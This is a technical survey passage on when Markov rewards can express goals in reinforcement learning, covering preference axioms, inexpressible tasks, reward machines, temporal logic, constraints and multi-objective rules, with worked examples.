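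These four axioms already give a reward of a kind. After history $h$, one can reward the next transition $t$ by the utility it adds, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, and the rewards then sum to the utility of the whole history. But this reward depends on everything that has happened so far, like the one in Leike and colleagues' argument that a suitable reward always exists. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Let $t \cdot A$ be lottery $A$ with the transition $t$, an observation and an action, placed in front of it. The axiom requires that each transition has a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

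$$\frac{1}{\gamma(t)+1}(t \cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{\gamma(t)+1}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{\gamma(t)+1}(t \cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{\gamma(t)+1}A$$

In terms of utilities, this is $u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$. Putting the same transition in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor that depends only on that transition. The version with lotteries expresses the same condition using only preferences.

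Suppose a person will flip a fair coin to choose between two evenings out, and an hour on the bus has to come before one of them. If $\gamma(t) = 1$ for the bus ride, the person does not mind which evening it delays. If $\gamma(t)$ is less than 1, they would rather it delay the less enjoyable one.

A care robot's goal of giving a patient exactly one pill a day violates the axiom. If the patient has had no pill today, giving one is better than not giving one. Adding "the robot gives a pill" to the start of both futures reverses this preference, because giving a second pill is worse than not giving one. Discounting can't produce this reversal, because multiplying a positive difference in value by a discount factor between 0 and 1 never makes it negative.

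The reward follows from the axiom in one step. Let $B$ be the empty history, with utility 0, and define $r(t)$ as the utility of the transition $t$ by itself. Then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Applying this repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives $r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3)$, a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Conversely, preferences based on any such sum satisfy all five axioms. The axioms are necessary as well as sufficient, so anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts all of them.

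Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers $r$ and $\gamma$ from a person's preferences. It needs only histories of up to two transitions, because the utility of repeating a transition $t$ is $u(t \cdot t) = r(t)(1 + \gamma(t))$. For example, if one can is worth 1 and two cans in a row are worth 1.9, the discount is 0.9. The algorithm takes little computation, but the person has to give consistent break-even probabilities for every transition.

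The resulting reward is unique up to scale. This is consistent with Ng and Russell's observation that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. Behaviour in one environment shows only which available policy is best, whereas the theorem starts from every comparison between lotteries over histories, including histories that the environment could never produce.

Since the preferences are defined without reference to an environment, the same $r$ and $\gamma$ rank policies correctly in every environment with the same observations and actions. This is the clearest theoretical support for calling rewards transferable, but it requires the observations to include everything that matters. If the agent cannot observe a fall, no reward on its observations can penalise one. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to a designer who observes more than the agent and sends it rewards it could not have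 computed itself. The designer's observations can also include the extra memory that makes a reward Markov, so the care robot's goal can satisfy the fifth axiom.

### Discounts that vary

The discount in the theorem can differ from one transition to the next, whereas most reinforcement learning uses one constant. Even ordinary episodic tasks need some variation, since the discount is zero when the episode ends and positive before that. Silviu Pitis argued in 2019 that a fixed discount cannot capture all the preferences we might consider rational. According to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, he added two axioms and an assumption to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and applied them to pairs of a state and a policy.

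Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh simplified this by considering finite trajectories and adding a single axiom, memorylessness. It requires that the ranking of possible futures from a state not depend on how the agent reached that state. The utility then has the form $u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau)$, where $t$ is the first transition, $\tau$ is the rest of the trajectory, and the multiplier $m(t)$ can be any positive number. Bowling and colleagues later proved that memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom without the upper limit of 1 on the discount. A multiplier above 1 means that a transition makes later ones matter more, but utilities can grow without bound if the agent can repeat that transition forever.

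To see what a varying multiplier adds, suppose a worker chooses between a night shift worth 2 and a day shift worth 1. Afterwards she chooses between a concert worth 4 and a film worth 3.5. The night shift leaves her so tired that she enjoys whatever follows half as much. She prefers the concert to the film after either shift, so her preferences are memoryless. But the night shift and the concert together are worth $2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4$, while the day shift and the film are worth $1 + 3.5 = 4.5$. She therefore prefers the day shift and the film, even though the night shift and the concert are each worth more on their own. This could not happen if the rewards were added without a multiplier.

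A plain sum requires a stronger axiom, additivity, under which $m(t) = 1$ for every $t$. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh represent ordinary discounting separately, as a chance that the process ends at each step. They describe an even stronger axiom for goals where only the result counts, as in chess but not in gymnastics. Under this axiom, the utility of a trajectory is the value of some function at its last state minus the function's value at its first state.

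Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that inverse reinforcement learning may give poor results unless the person's preferences are additive. Their result also means that a developer who transfers only the worker's rewards to a new environment would give an agent the wrong preferences there, because the reward and the multiplier together define the goal.

Varying discounts cannot represent every kind of impatience. Many people would rather have \$110 in 101 days than \$100 in 100 days, but once the 100 days have passed, they take the \$100 immediately rather than wait another day for \$110. Both options begin with the same 100-day wait, so under memorylessness that wait cannot affect which one is better.

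### Rankings of policies in one environment

Abel and colleagues start from behaviour in a known environment. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and has to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. The task can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy is worse;
- a partial ordering of policies, in which Alice may rank some as great, some as good and some as bad, and leave others unranked;
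- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least the subgoal in under twenty".

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" shows that, for each form of task it considers, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is always moving in the same direction on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Suppose the agent can start on any square. If "always up" and "always right" both earn the maximum from every square, then up and right are both optimal moves everywhere, so a policy that zigzags between them is also optimal. The reward can't depend on the direction the agent moved before, because the state records only its position.

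The smallest example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues compare it to the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is. The care robot has this task if its only states are morning and evening, which alternate whatever it does, and it should give a pill in exactly one of them. Let $m$ and $e$ be the rewards for giving a pill in the morning and in the evening, with 0 for giving none. Leaving out discounting, the policies earn the following per day:

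| Policy | Acceptable? | Reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Morning only | yes | $m$ |
| Evening only | yes | $e$ |
| Both | no | $m + e$ |
| Neither | no | 0 |

The rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to $m + e$, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting changes the weight of $e$, but the argument still holds.

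The proof is this short because the robot's actions do not affect the next state, but Abel and colleagues show that the task is inexpressible under any dynamics or discount. In general, this follows from the property that makes policy iteration work, which is that an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the policy's value. The two acceptable policies differ in both states, so changing one into the other this way always produces "both" or "neither" as an intermediate step.

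When a reward cannot express a task, the problem may appear only in a new environment. For example, a designer might settle for one acceptable policy, rewarding the robot for giving the pill in the morning and penalising it for giving one in the evening. This works until the patient starts going out in the mornings. The robot then cannot give the morning pill and skips the evening one, because its reward does not encode that either time is acceptable.

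Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement: acceptable policies may differ in value as long as they all have higher value than the unacceptable ones. This makes more tasks expressible. If the robot should take the patient for a walk at least once a day, a reward of 1 per walk ranks every acceptable policy above taking no walks. It also ranks two walks above one, a preference the designer didn't specify.

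### Testing whether a reward exists

For a finite environment, a linear programme can determine whether a task is expressible. It uses the same dot product of occupancy measure $\rho$ and reward as the planning problem, but it takes the occupancies of the relevant policies as given and searches over rewards:

$$\max_{R,\,\epsilon}\; \epsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad R \cdot \rho_g = R \cdot \rho_{g'} \quad \text{and} \quad R \cdot \rho_f + \epsilon \le R \cdot \rho_g$$

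where $g$ and $g'$ are acceptable policies, $f$ is an unacceptable one, and the rewards stay within fixed bounds. If the largest possible margin $\epsilon$ is positive, the solution is a reward that expresses the task. Otherwise there is none. In the pill task, the constraints force $\epsilon$ to be zero or less.

The algorithm needs constraints only for the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. These are enough because any worse policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and that sequence must pass through one of them. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, but each has only eight neighbours that differ in a single state. The algorithm therefore runs in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the number of acceptable policies. This depends on letting rewards take any value,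 since Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem restricted to the rewards 0 and 1 is NP-hard.

They used this test to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Most of their environments had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and randomly chosen dynamics. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many a reward could express. In nearly all settings, some sets could not be expressed. The expressible share fell as the sets grew, and it fell sharply as the policies within a set became more different. More sets were expressible under the looser requirement.

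The experiment shows that inexpressible sets also occur outside contrived cases. It is much weaker evidence of how often people want something inexpressible, because people do not choose tasks by drawing policies at random. Abel and colleagues also caution that the trends may be specific to their environments.

A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the algorithm constructs. It used the grid with the fire, where a move went sideways 35% of the time and the two acceptable policies were extremely cautious next to the fire. Over 50 runs with the constructed reward, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. The constructed reward had an advantage because it already contains a great deal of information about the right policy, so the result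 is evidence that such rewards are usable, not that they are better.

### One task in several environments

A designer who knows all the environments an agent may face can combine their constraints in one linear programme to look for a reward that works in every environment. Such a reward may not exist, even if the task is expressible in each environment separately. Abel and colleagues' proof uses two environments, each a building with two rooms, and the agent starts in a random room. In the first building, a red button keeps the agent where it is and a green button moves it to the other room. In the second, the buttons do the opposite. The task in both is to press red in room 1 and green in room 2.

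In the first building, this policy takes the agent to room 1 and keeps it there, so a reward of 1 for room 1 and −1 for room 2 expresses the task. In the second building, the same policy leads to room 2, so the designer needs the opposite reward. No reward that depends only on the room works in both buildings. Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer must know exactly which environment the agent will be in.

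Their proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, and in this example a reward for pressing the right button would work in both buildings. They suspect that similar cases exist for other rewards, and for rankings of policies a simple case confirms this. Suppose a security robot patrols a warehouse and an office and can be fast or careful in each. The designer wants "always fast" and "always careful" to be equally good, and "fast in the warehouse, careful in the office" to be better than either. If the robot spends equal time in the two places, the gain from being fast in the warehouse must equal the loss from being fast in the office. If a new schedule puts it in the warehouse three quarters of the time, the loss must be three times the gain. No reward on states and actions satisfies both conditions.

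This is consistent with the result of Bowling and colleagues, whose rewards hold in every environment, because the two results start from different information. Bowling and colleagues start from a ranking of histories, which stays the same when the environment changes, while the ranking of policies changes along with their consequences. Abel and colleagues instead hold the ranking of policies fixed while the consequences change. Someone who cares which room the agent ends up in would not want it to press the same buttons in both buildings. A ranking of histories can also express a preference about the buttons themselves, since histories include actions. The security robot's designer has no good reason to keep the two policies exactly tied once the schedule has changed.

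Bowling and colleagues trace the inexpressible tasks in a single environment to two causes. In some tasks, the designer prefers one policy to another even though the two differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Both policies produce identical histories, so on this account no difference in outcome could justify the preference. In others, like the pill task, the value of an action depends on what the agent does elsewhere, which violates temporal indifference. These tasks are often reasonable, and the same extra memory can make them expressible. Automata called reward machines can supply this memory.

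### Several rewards, risk and the ability to go back

Skalse and Abate look at three common families of goals. With the discount fixed, they ask when a single Markov reward gives the same ranking of policies as the original goal.

One family of objectives combines several rewards, as when a taxi should be safe, punctual and economical. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce such an objective's ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. This is because the expected return of a single reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so if it depends on the policy only through the separate expected returns, it must be linear in those too. The result resembles John Harsanyi's theorem in social choice theory that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

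Many sensible rules for combining objectives cannot be written as weighted sums. Suppose one taxi policy scores 10 for safety and 0 for punctuality, another scores 0 and 10, and a third tosses a coin to choose between them, averaging 5 on each. A designer who judges each policy by its lower score prefers the third. But under any single reward, a coin toss between two policies is never better than both. A strict priority for safety means that no gain in punctuality can make up for even the smallest loss of safety. This violates continuity, because there is no break-even gamble. Apart from trivial cases, weighted sums also cannot express a rule that counts how many targets a policy meets, or one that maximises one reward subject to a minimum on another.

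Bowling and colleagues show that limits of this last type conflict with independence. For example, a courier firm might want as many deliveries as possible with at most one expected accident a year. Plan A gives 50 deliveries and 1 accident, and plan B gives 80 deliveries and 1.5 accidents, so the firm has to choose A. If a coin toss will first decide whether the firm closes for the year, plan A averages 25 deliveries and 0.5 accidents, and plan B averages 40 and 0.75. Both plans now meet the limit, so the firm prefers B. But if the toss keeps the firm open, it will want to switch back to A, although it has learned nothing new about either plan. Bowling and colleagues consider this reversal harder to defend than a violation of independence itself. A firm that has to promise a regulator a certain average might still accept it.

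The second family involves risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually explain such choices with a concave function of the return, such as its square root, which gives the sure reward a utility of 2.24 and the gamble an expected utility of 1.66. These preferences satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. But Skalse and Abate prove that, with a fixed discount of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards can rank all trajectories in the same order only if one return is the other rescaled and shifted. That rules out every strictly concave function of the return.

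A Markov reward cannot always express a utility over total earnings, because the right choice can depend on what the agent has already earned. For example, an agent with square-root utility might choose between a sure 5 and an even chance of 0 or 11. If it has nothing, it takes the sure 5, because $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ is more than the gamble's average utility of $\sqrt{11}/2 \approx 1.66$. If it already has 100, it takes the gamble, because the average of $\sqrt{100}$ and $\sqrt{111}$ is about 10.27, which is more than $\sqrt{105} \approx 10.25$. A Markov reward makes the choice the same in both cases unless the running total is added to the state. Skalse and Abate note a related exception for environments shaped like a tree, where the final state reveals the whole history, but a reward built for one such environment would no longer give the same behaviour in another.

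The fixed discount also matters here. Take the utility $1 - e^{-\alpha G}$ of an undiscounted total $G$, where a larger $\alpha$ means more aversion to risk. When a transition with reward $r$ comes first,

$$1 - e^{-\alpha (r + G)} = \left(1 - e^{-\alpha r}\right) + e^{-\alpha r}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha G}\right)$$

This has the form $r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$, where the discount $e^{-\alpha r}$ is at most 1 if rewards are never negative. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the sure 5 has a utility of 0.39 and the gamble has a utility of 0.33. A Markov reward can therefore express this form of risk aversion if the discount may vary, although Skalse and Abate show that it cannot with a fixed discount.

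Other attitudes to risk violate independence itself. In a 1953 example, Maurice Allais compared a sure \$1 million with a gamble that has an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the people who take the sure million also prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million, though the only change is that an 89% chance of \$1 million has been removed from both options. No utility function over outcomes fits both choices, so adding memory to the state does not help. The designer must either give up these preferences or use something other than an expected sum of rewards.

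Skalse and Abate call their third family modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which requires the agent to keep the ability to return, even if it never does. They write such a goal as a reward $R(s, a, P)$ that takes the dynamics $P$ as an extra input. An equivalent ordinary reward exists for any one environment, but no single ordinary reward is equivalent across all environments unless the dependence on the dynamics makes no difference to the ranking of policies.

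Suppose the door to an archive locks behind anyone who enters, and the designer gives a robot −1 for going in. If someone repairs the archive door and the storeroom door develops the same fault, the robot will avoid the archive needlessly and walk into the storeroom. Replanning with a perfect model does not help, because the reward penalizes entering the archive, while the designer cared about whether the robot could get out. Bowling and colleagues' theorem does not cover this goal unless the observations record which rooms allow a way back, since a history otherwise contains only what happened. Skalse and Abate expect modal goals, which depend on what the agent could do, to be useful for agents that move from a simulator to the real world. An agent that avoids states from which it could quickly get into danger has some protection if the danger is greater than it was in the simulator.

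### Values that resist comparison

All these theorems assume that a goal consists of preferences. Abel and colleagues question this in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, beginning with completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang to argue that there may be no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Chang compares such pairs to a stick and a billiard ball, since one may be longer or heavier but neither is simply "greater".

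Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs should take whichever one offers slightly more money, but someone who cannot compare a career in music with one in law may still be unable to choose after the law firm adds \$100 to its offer. A reward function cannot represent this, because it gives each policy a number, so any two policies are either ranked or tied.

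An agent has to choose between options whatever its designer believes about values, but that does not make its choice an expression of what people want. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat a set of acceptable policies or a similar specification as an incomplete set of preferences, which one can usually complete in more than one way. A reward can respect every comparison that people made and still add others that they did not make. The reward does not mark which comparisons were added, so an agent that has only the reward cannot tell which trade-offs it should check with someone before acting on them.

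People also give inconsistent answers about what they prefer, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in many experiments. Bowling and colleagues respond that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and that their theorem assumes only that people's goals can be stated rationally. Inconsistent answers therefore don't refute the theorem, but designers still have to find consistent preferences behind them. There is a definite preference to find if the inconsistency is a mistake, such as a slip in arithmetic, but if it reflects a real conflict between values, the designer has to make a decision that the person has not made.

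*Three Dogmas* also raises the more radical objection that preferences are only one language for describing goals, and that there are probably others. If someone's aim is to keep a promise or do a job well, a ranking of all possible histories may describe it poorly, even if they could produce one. The theorems cannot settle this because they start from preferences. Abel and colleagues recommend that designers know what the five axioms require and remain open to other ways of stating a goal, including constraints and logical formulas, but they do not propose abandoning rewards on these grounds.

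## Theory of the alternatives: logic, automata, constraints and several rewards

When no Markov reward expresses an objective, a designer can let the reward depend on past events, describe acceptable behaviour in logic, require some penalties to stay below a limit, or combine several rewards by a rule other than a weighted sum. These methods let an agent plan for more objectives, but some make planning much harder, and they differ in how well they work when the dynamics change.

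### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed list of internal states, that runs alongside the environment. It keeps the rewards and uses its states as memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first published the idea in 2018 and developed it in *Reward Machines* (2020). A labelling function identifies events in each transition, such as a robot picking up coffee. The machine changes state in response, and its current state determines which rewards the agent can get.

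In the main example, a robot should bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine gives no reward in its first state. Once the robot has the coffee, the machine moves to a second state, in which reaching the office earns a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward.

A machine with five states can also express the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, which is impossible for a Markov reward. It has a start state and one state for each direction:

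| Machine state | Agent's move | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | any direction $d$ | $d$ | 1 |
| $d$ | direction $d$ again | $d$ | 1 |
| $d$ | any other direction | $d$ | 0 |

An agent that keeps to its first direction earns 1 at every step, whichever direction that was, and an agent that zigzags earns less.

The same move from the same square can now earn 1 or 0, so the rewards are not Markov on the grid. They are Markov on pairs $\langle s,u\rangle$ of a grid square and a machine state. The planner therefore works on a larger MDP with the transition probabilities

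$$P'(\langle s',u'\rangle \mid \langle s,u\rangle, a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $L$ gives the events in the transition and $\delta$ gives the machine's next state. A grid of 100 squares becomes an MDP with 500 states. A sweep of value iteration takes only five times as much work, because the machine's next state follows from the transition and adds no further outcomes to average over. But the number of machine states can double with each further yes-or-no fact that the machine has to remember.

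A machine has a finite number of states, so it can count only up to a fixed limit. It can time a pill every eight hours, but to check that a robot returns exactly as many library books as it has borrowed, it would need a separate state for every possible number of books.

A reward machine refers to events rather than probabilities, so a planner can reuse it with a new model when the dynamics change. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) calls a machine abstract if its rewards depend only on the detected events. A designer can attach an abstract machine to an environment with different states if a labelling function recognises the same events there. The resulting behaviour depends heavily on that function. For example, a robot meant to deliver coffee will deliver empty cups if the function labels them as coffee.

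### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes which infinite sequences of events are acceptable. A formula combines basic statements about the state, such as "the robot is at A", using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time: $X$ (at the next step), $F$ (eventually), $G$ (always) and $U$ (until). *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses three standard control tasks in LTL. Balancing a pole is $G\,\text{up}$, driving a car up a hill is $F\,\text{goal}$, and swinging up a pendulum and keeping it there is $FG\,\text{up}$.

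A robot that should patrol A and B for ever and never enter C has the formula

$$GF\,A \;\wedge\; GF\,B \;\wedge\; G\,\neg C$$

Here $GF\,A$ means that, at every moment, another visit to A is still to come. Every course of events either satisfies or violates the formula, and the agent aims to maximise the probability of satisfying it.

If the dynamics are known, planning takes four steps:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton. For the patrol it has three states, "A next", "B next" and "failed". The robot completes a round each time it visits A and then B, and entering C leads to "failed" for good. The formula is true exactly when the robot completes infinitely many rounds.
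2. Combine the environment's states with the automaton's states, as with a reward machine.
3. Find the groups of combined states in which the robot can stay for ever while completing round after round.
4. Compute the policy with the highest probability of reaching one of these groups, and let the robot continue its rounds from there.

The last two steps take polynomial time in the number of combined states, but the automaton can be enormous. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) cites a worst case in which the complexity of the translation grows double-exponentially with the number of basic statements. A function such as $2^{2^n}$ is 256 for $n = 3$ and over four billion for $n = 5$.

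LTL can express objectives that are out of reach for any discounted reward, even one with memory. Suppose the agent at the river can cross by a bridge that holds with probability 0.95, or wait for a ferry that never sinks and takes it across with probability $q$ at each step. Under $F\,\text{goal}$ the ferry is better for every $q$ above zero, because the agent is certain to arrive in the end. With a reward of 1 on arrival, the bridge is worth 0.95 and the ferry is worth

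$$\frac{q}{1 - \gamma(1-q)}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the ferry is better only if $q$ is above about 0.16. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 lowers this threshold but does not remove it. Alur and colleagues prove more generally that in some environments, no single discounted reward leads to the best policy for reaching a goal under all possible transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the whole history.

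This counts against rewards only if delay does not matter. Under $F\,\text{goal}$, a ferry that is likely to take a million years is still better than the bridge. Few people would agree, and most probably want the agent to arrive within a reasonable time.

Replacing the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step removes the preference for early rewards. Alur and colleagues show that a reward machine with this average can express reaching a goal or avoiding a danger, but leave open whether the same holds for every LTL formula. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it does, though the machine may have to be specific to the environment's states and actions. It also shows that average rewards without memory are not enough in general.

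### Formulas under unknown dynamics

The difficulty is more serious for an agent that has to learn the dynamics by trial and error. The usual standard for a learning guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which requires the agent to have a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a limited number of samples. The number of samples may grow polynomially with $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but it may not depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms that meet this standard exist for discounted rewards.

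Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if we can always tell whether it is true after some fixed number of steps. "Stay upright for two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal", "never enter C" and the patrol formula do not.

Their proof uses pairs of environments that look alike until something rare happens. In the simplest pair, an agent has two buttons that nearly always do nothing. One leads to the goal with probability $p$ per press, the other leads to a trap with probability $p$, and the two environments differ in which button does which. Pressing the right button for ever reaches the goal with certainty. Until the agent has seen one of the rare transitions, however, it can only guess. The number of samples it needs is at least

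$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 15 when $p = 0.1$, about 1,600 when $p = 0.001$ and about 1.6 million when $p$ is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know $p$, no number of samples is enough for every value of $p$. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on this example, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

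A discounted reward avoids the problem by making the choice matter very little. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at the goal and $p = 10^{-6}$, the correct button has a value of about 0.0001, so an agent that guesses wrong loses almost nothing.

Alur and colleagues independently prove that no PAC algorithm exists for formulas of the form "never let this happen", and trace this to a weakness that also affects planning. They call an objective robust if a plan made with a slightly wrong model is still close to optimal. Discounted rewards are robust, but LTL formulas are not. Suppose a robot must choose one of two charging bays for good, and one of them starts a fire one night in a million. Under "never a fire", the safe bay satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the faulty bay with probability 0, since a fire will happen eventually. If a model places the fault in the wrong bay, its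 probabilities are off by only one in a million, but the planner will choose the faulty bay, which is the worst possible policy. If both bays carry some small risk, every policy satisfies the formula with probability 0, so all policies rank equally even if one bay is much safer.

These results cover the worst case over all environments, so a designer can recover guarantees by assuming more about the environment or asking for less. Yang and colleagues list several ways to do this. If the agent is given the smallest transition probability in advance, it can calculate how long to explore. An algorithm can report how close to optimal its policy is, although it may sometimes be unable to give an estimate. Designers can also change the logic, for example by discounting, or set a deadline. In the charging-bay example, "no fire in ten years" has a probability of about 99.6% in the faulty bay, so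 with this deadline a one-in-a-million error in the model changes little. *Do It for HER* (2026) uses a version of LTL for finite sequences of events, which sets such a deadline automatically if episodes have a maximum length.

Another response is to accept convergence in the limit, without a guarantee on how long it takes. Many algorithms of this kind turn the formula into a discounted reward on the combined states. They are correct if the discount is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on the unknown dynamics. In the ferry example, $\gamma$ has to exceed about 0.994 if $q = 0.1$, and about 0.9995 if $q = 0.01$. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, considers earlier algorithms with optimality guarantees impractical both for this reason and because they need too many samples. Shao's own method is also provably optimal and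 uses fewer samples. The 2024 result on average rewards includes an algorithm that converges for every LTL formula. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) continues the work on guarantees in the limit.

Brozovich and colleagues try to avoid building the automaton. They train a neural network, the predictor, to estimate the probability that the agent will satisfy the specification, given the history so far. A second network, the actor, chooses actions using the current state and the predictor's internal features, which replace the automaton's state. This works in theory if the predictor's error is at most $\epsilon$ and different automaton states always have satisfaction probabilities more than $4\epsilon$ apart. The predictions for two histories then differ by at most $2\epsilon$ if the histories lead to the same automaton state, and by more than $2\epsilon$ if they lead to different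 states.

In experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, the method outperformed others that use an explicit automaton. It also handled a grid task that requires matching one count to another, which no finite automaton can represent. But the $4\epsilon$ condition looks demanding early in training, when the agent almost never succeeds and all the probabilities are close to zero. The predictions also depend on the dynamics and the agent's current policy, whereas an automaton depends only on the formula. Brozovich and colleagues report that the learned features do transfer, and *SpecRLBench* (2026) is a benchmark for how well agents trained on specifications generalise.

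### Constraints

A constrained MDP has a reward to maximise and one or more costs whose expected totals must stay below a limit. In the linear programme for occupancy measures, a cost $c(s,a)$ with limit $d$ adds one line:

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d$$

The problem remains a linear programme, so a planner can still solve it in polynomial time.

Suppose the designer at the river keeps the original rewards and allows at most 0.02 expected falls per trip. In dry weather the bridge has an expected return of 8 with 0.05 expected falls, and the road has a return of 5.39 with none. An agent that must always use the same route has to take the road, but one that takes the bridge 40% of the time has exactly 0.02 expected falls and an expected return of 6.43. The best policy under a constraint is therefore often random. With $K$ limits, though, some optimal policy randomises in at most $K$ states,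 because a linear programme has an optimal solution with no more non-zero variables than constraints.

No single reward makes this mixture better than both of the routes. An extra penalty of 52.2 per fall gives the two routes the same value, so the mixture becomes optimal, but so does taking the bridge every time. The penalty that balances the routes also changes with the weather:

| Chance that the bridge holds | Share of trips by bridge | Expected return | Extra penalty that balances the routes |
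|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 6.43 | 52.2 |
| 0.90 | 20% | 5.71 | 16.1 |
| 0.70 | 0% | 5.39 | none, as the road is already better |

Unlike the limit of 0.02, the penalty needs adjusting when conditions change. If a designer kept the penalty of 52.2 when the chance fell to 0.90, the agent would never use the bridge. With the penalty of 16.1 in dry weather, it would always use the bridge and fall two and a half times as often as the limit allows.

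A constraint thus transfers better than a penalty if people care about the limit itself, as when a regulator sets it. If they care about how bad a fall is, the penalty transfers better, because a constrained agent will use up its whole allowance of falls for even a tiny gain. Under new dynamics, there may also be no policy that meets the limit. A limit on an expected total still allows the event on any single trip, and here the agent takes a 5% risk of a fall on 40% of dry days.

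### Several rewards and a non-linear rule

A designer can keep several rewards separate and combine them by a rule that no single reward can reproduce, such as judging a policy by its lowest score on any of them. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) distinguishes two kinds of rule. An outer rule applies to the expected returns, and an inner rule applies to the returns of each course of events, before averaging.

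The coin toss between a safe taxi policy and a punctual one averages 5 on each score, so the outer rule, which takes the lower score after averaging, gives it 5. But if every trip scores 10 on one and 0 on the other, the inner rule, which takes the lower score on each trip before averaging, gives it 0. The outer rule might suit someone who looks at a fleet's annual averages, but passengers experience one trip at a time and would probably prefer the inner rule.

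Planning for the outer version is easy here, because the planner only has to add a variable $z$ to the linear programme, require it to be no greater than either expected return, and maximise it. To give safety strict priority, the planner solves two linear programmes. The first finds the highest achievable safety score, and the second maximises punctuality among the policies that reach it. The inner version needs the running total of every reward in the state, as with the agent that has several attempts at a problem and counts only the best. If each of two totals can take 100 values, the planner has 10,000 times as many states.

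When the dynamics change, the planner recomputes the trade-off using the same rewards and rule. A designer who had replaced the rule with fixed weights would have to choose new weights.

### Objectives on occupancy measures

An objective can also be a function of how often the agent does each thing. Suppose a cleaning robot should divide its time evenly between a kitchen and a hall. If $k$ and $h$ are the shares of its time in each room, the designer can ask it to maximise $-(k^2 + h^2)$, which is highest when both are one half. If the robot instead earns a fixed reward for each moment in a given room, an even split can never score higher than spending all its time in the room with the higher reward.

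A planner can still solve the problem by planning for a sequence of ordinary rewards. In each round, it uses the slope of the objective at the current shares as the reward, plans for that reward, and mixes the resulting occupancies with the current ones. If the robot starts by spending all its time in the kitchen, the slopes are −2 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall, so the first plan is to stay in the hall. Mixing the two plans equally gives each room a share of one half. The slopes are then −1 for both rooms, so no plan scores higher than the current one and the procedure stops.

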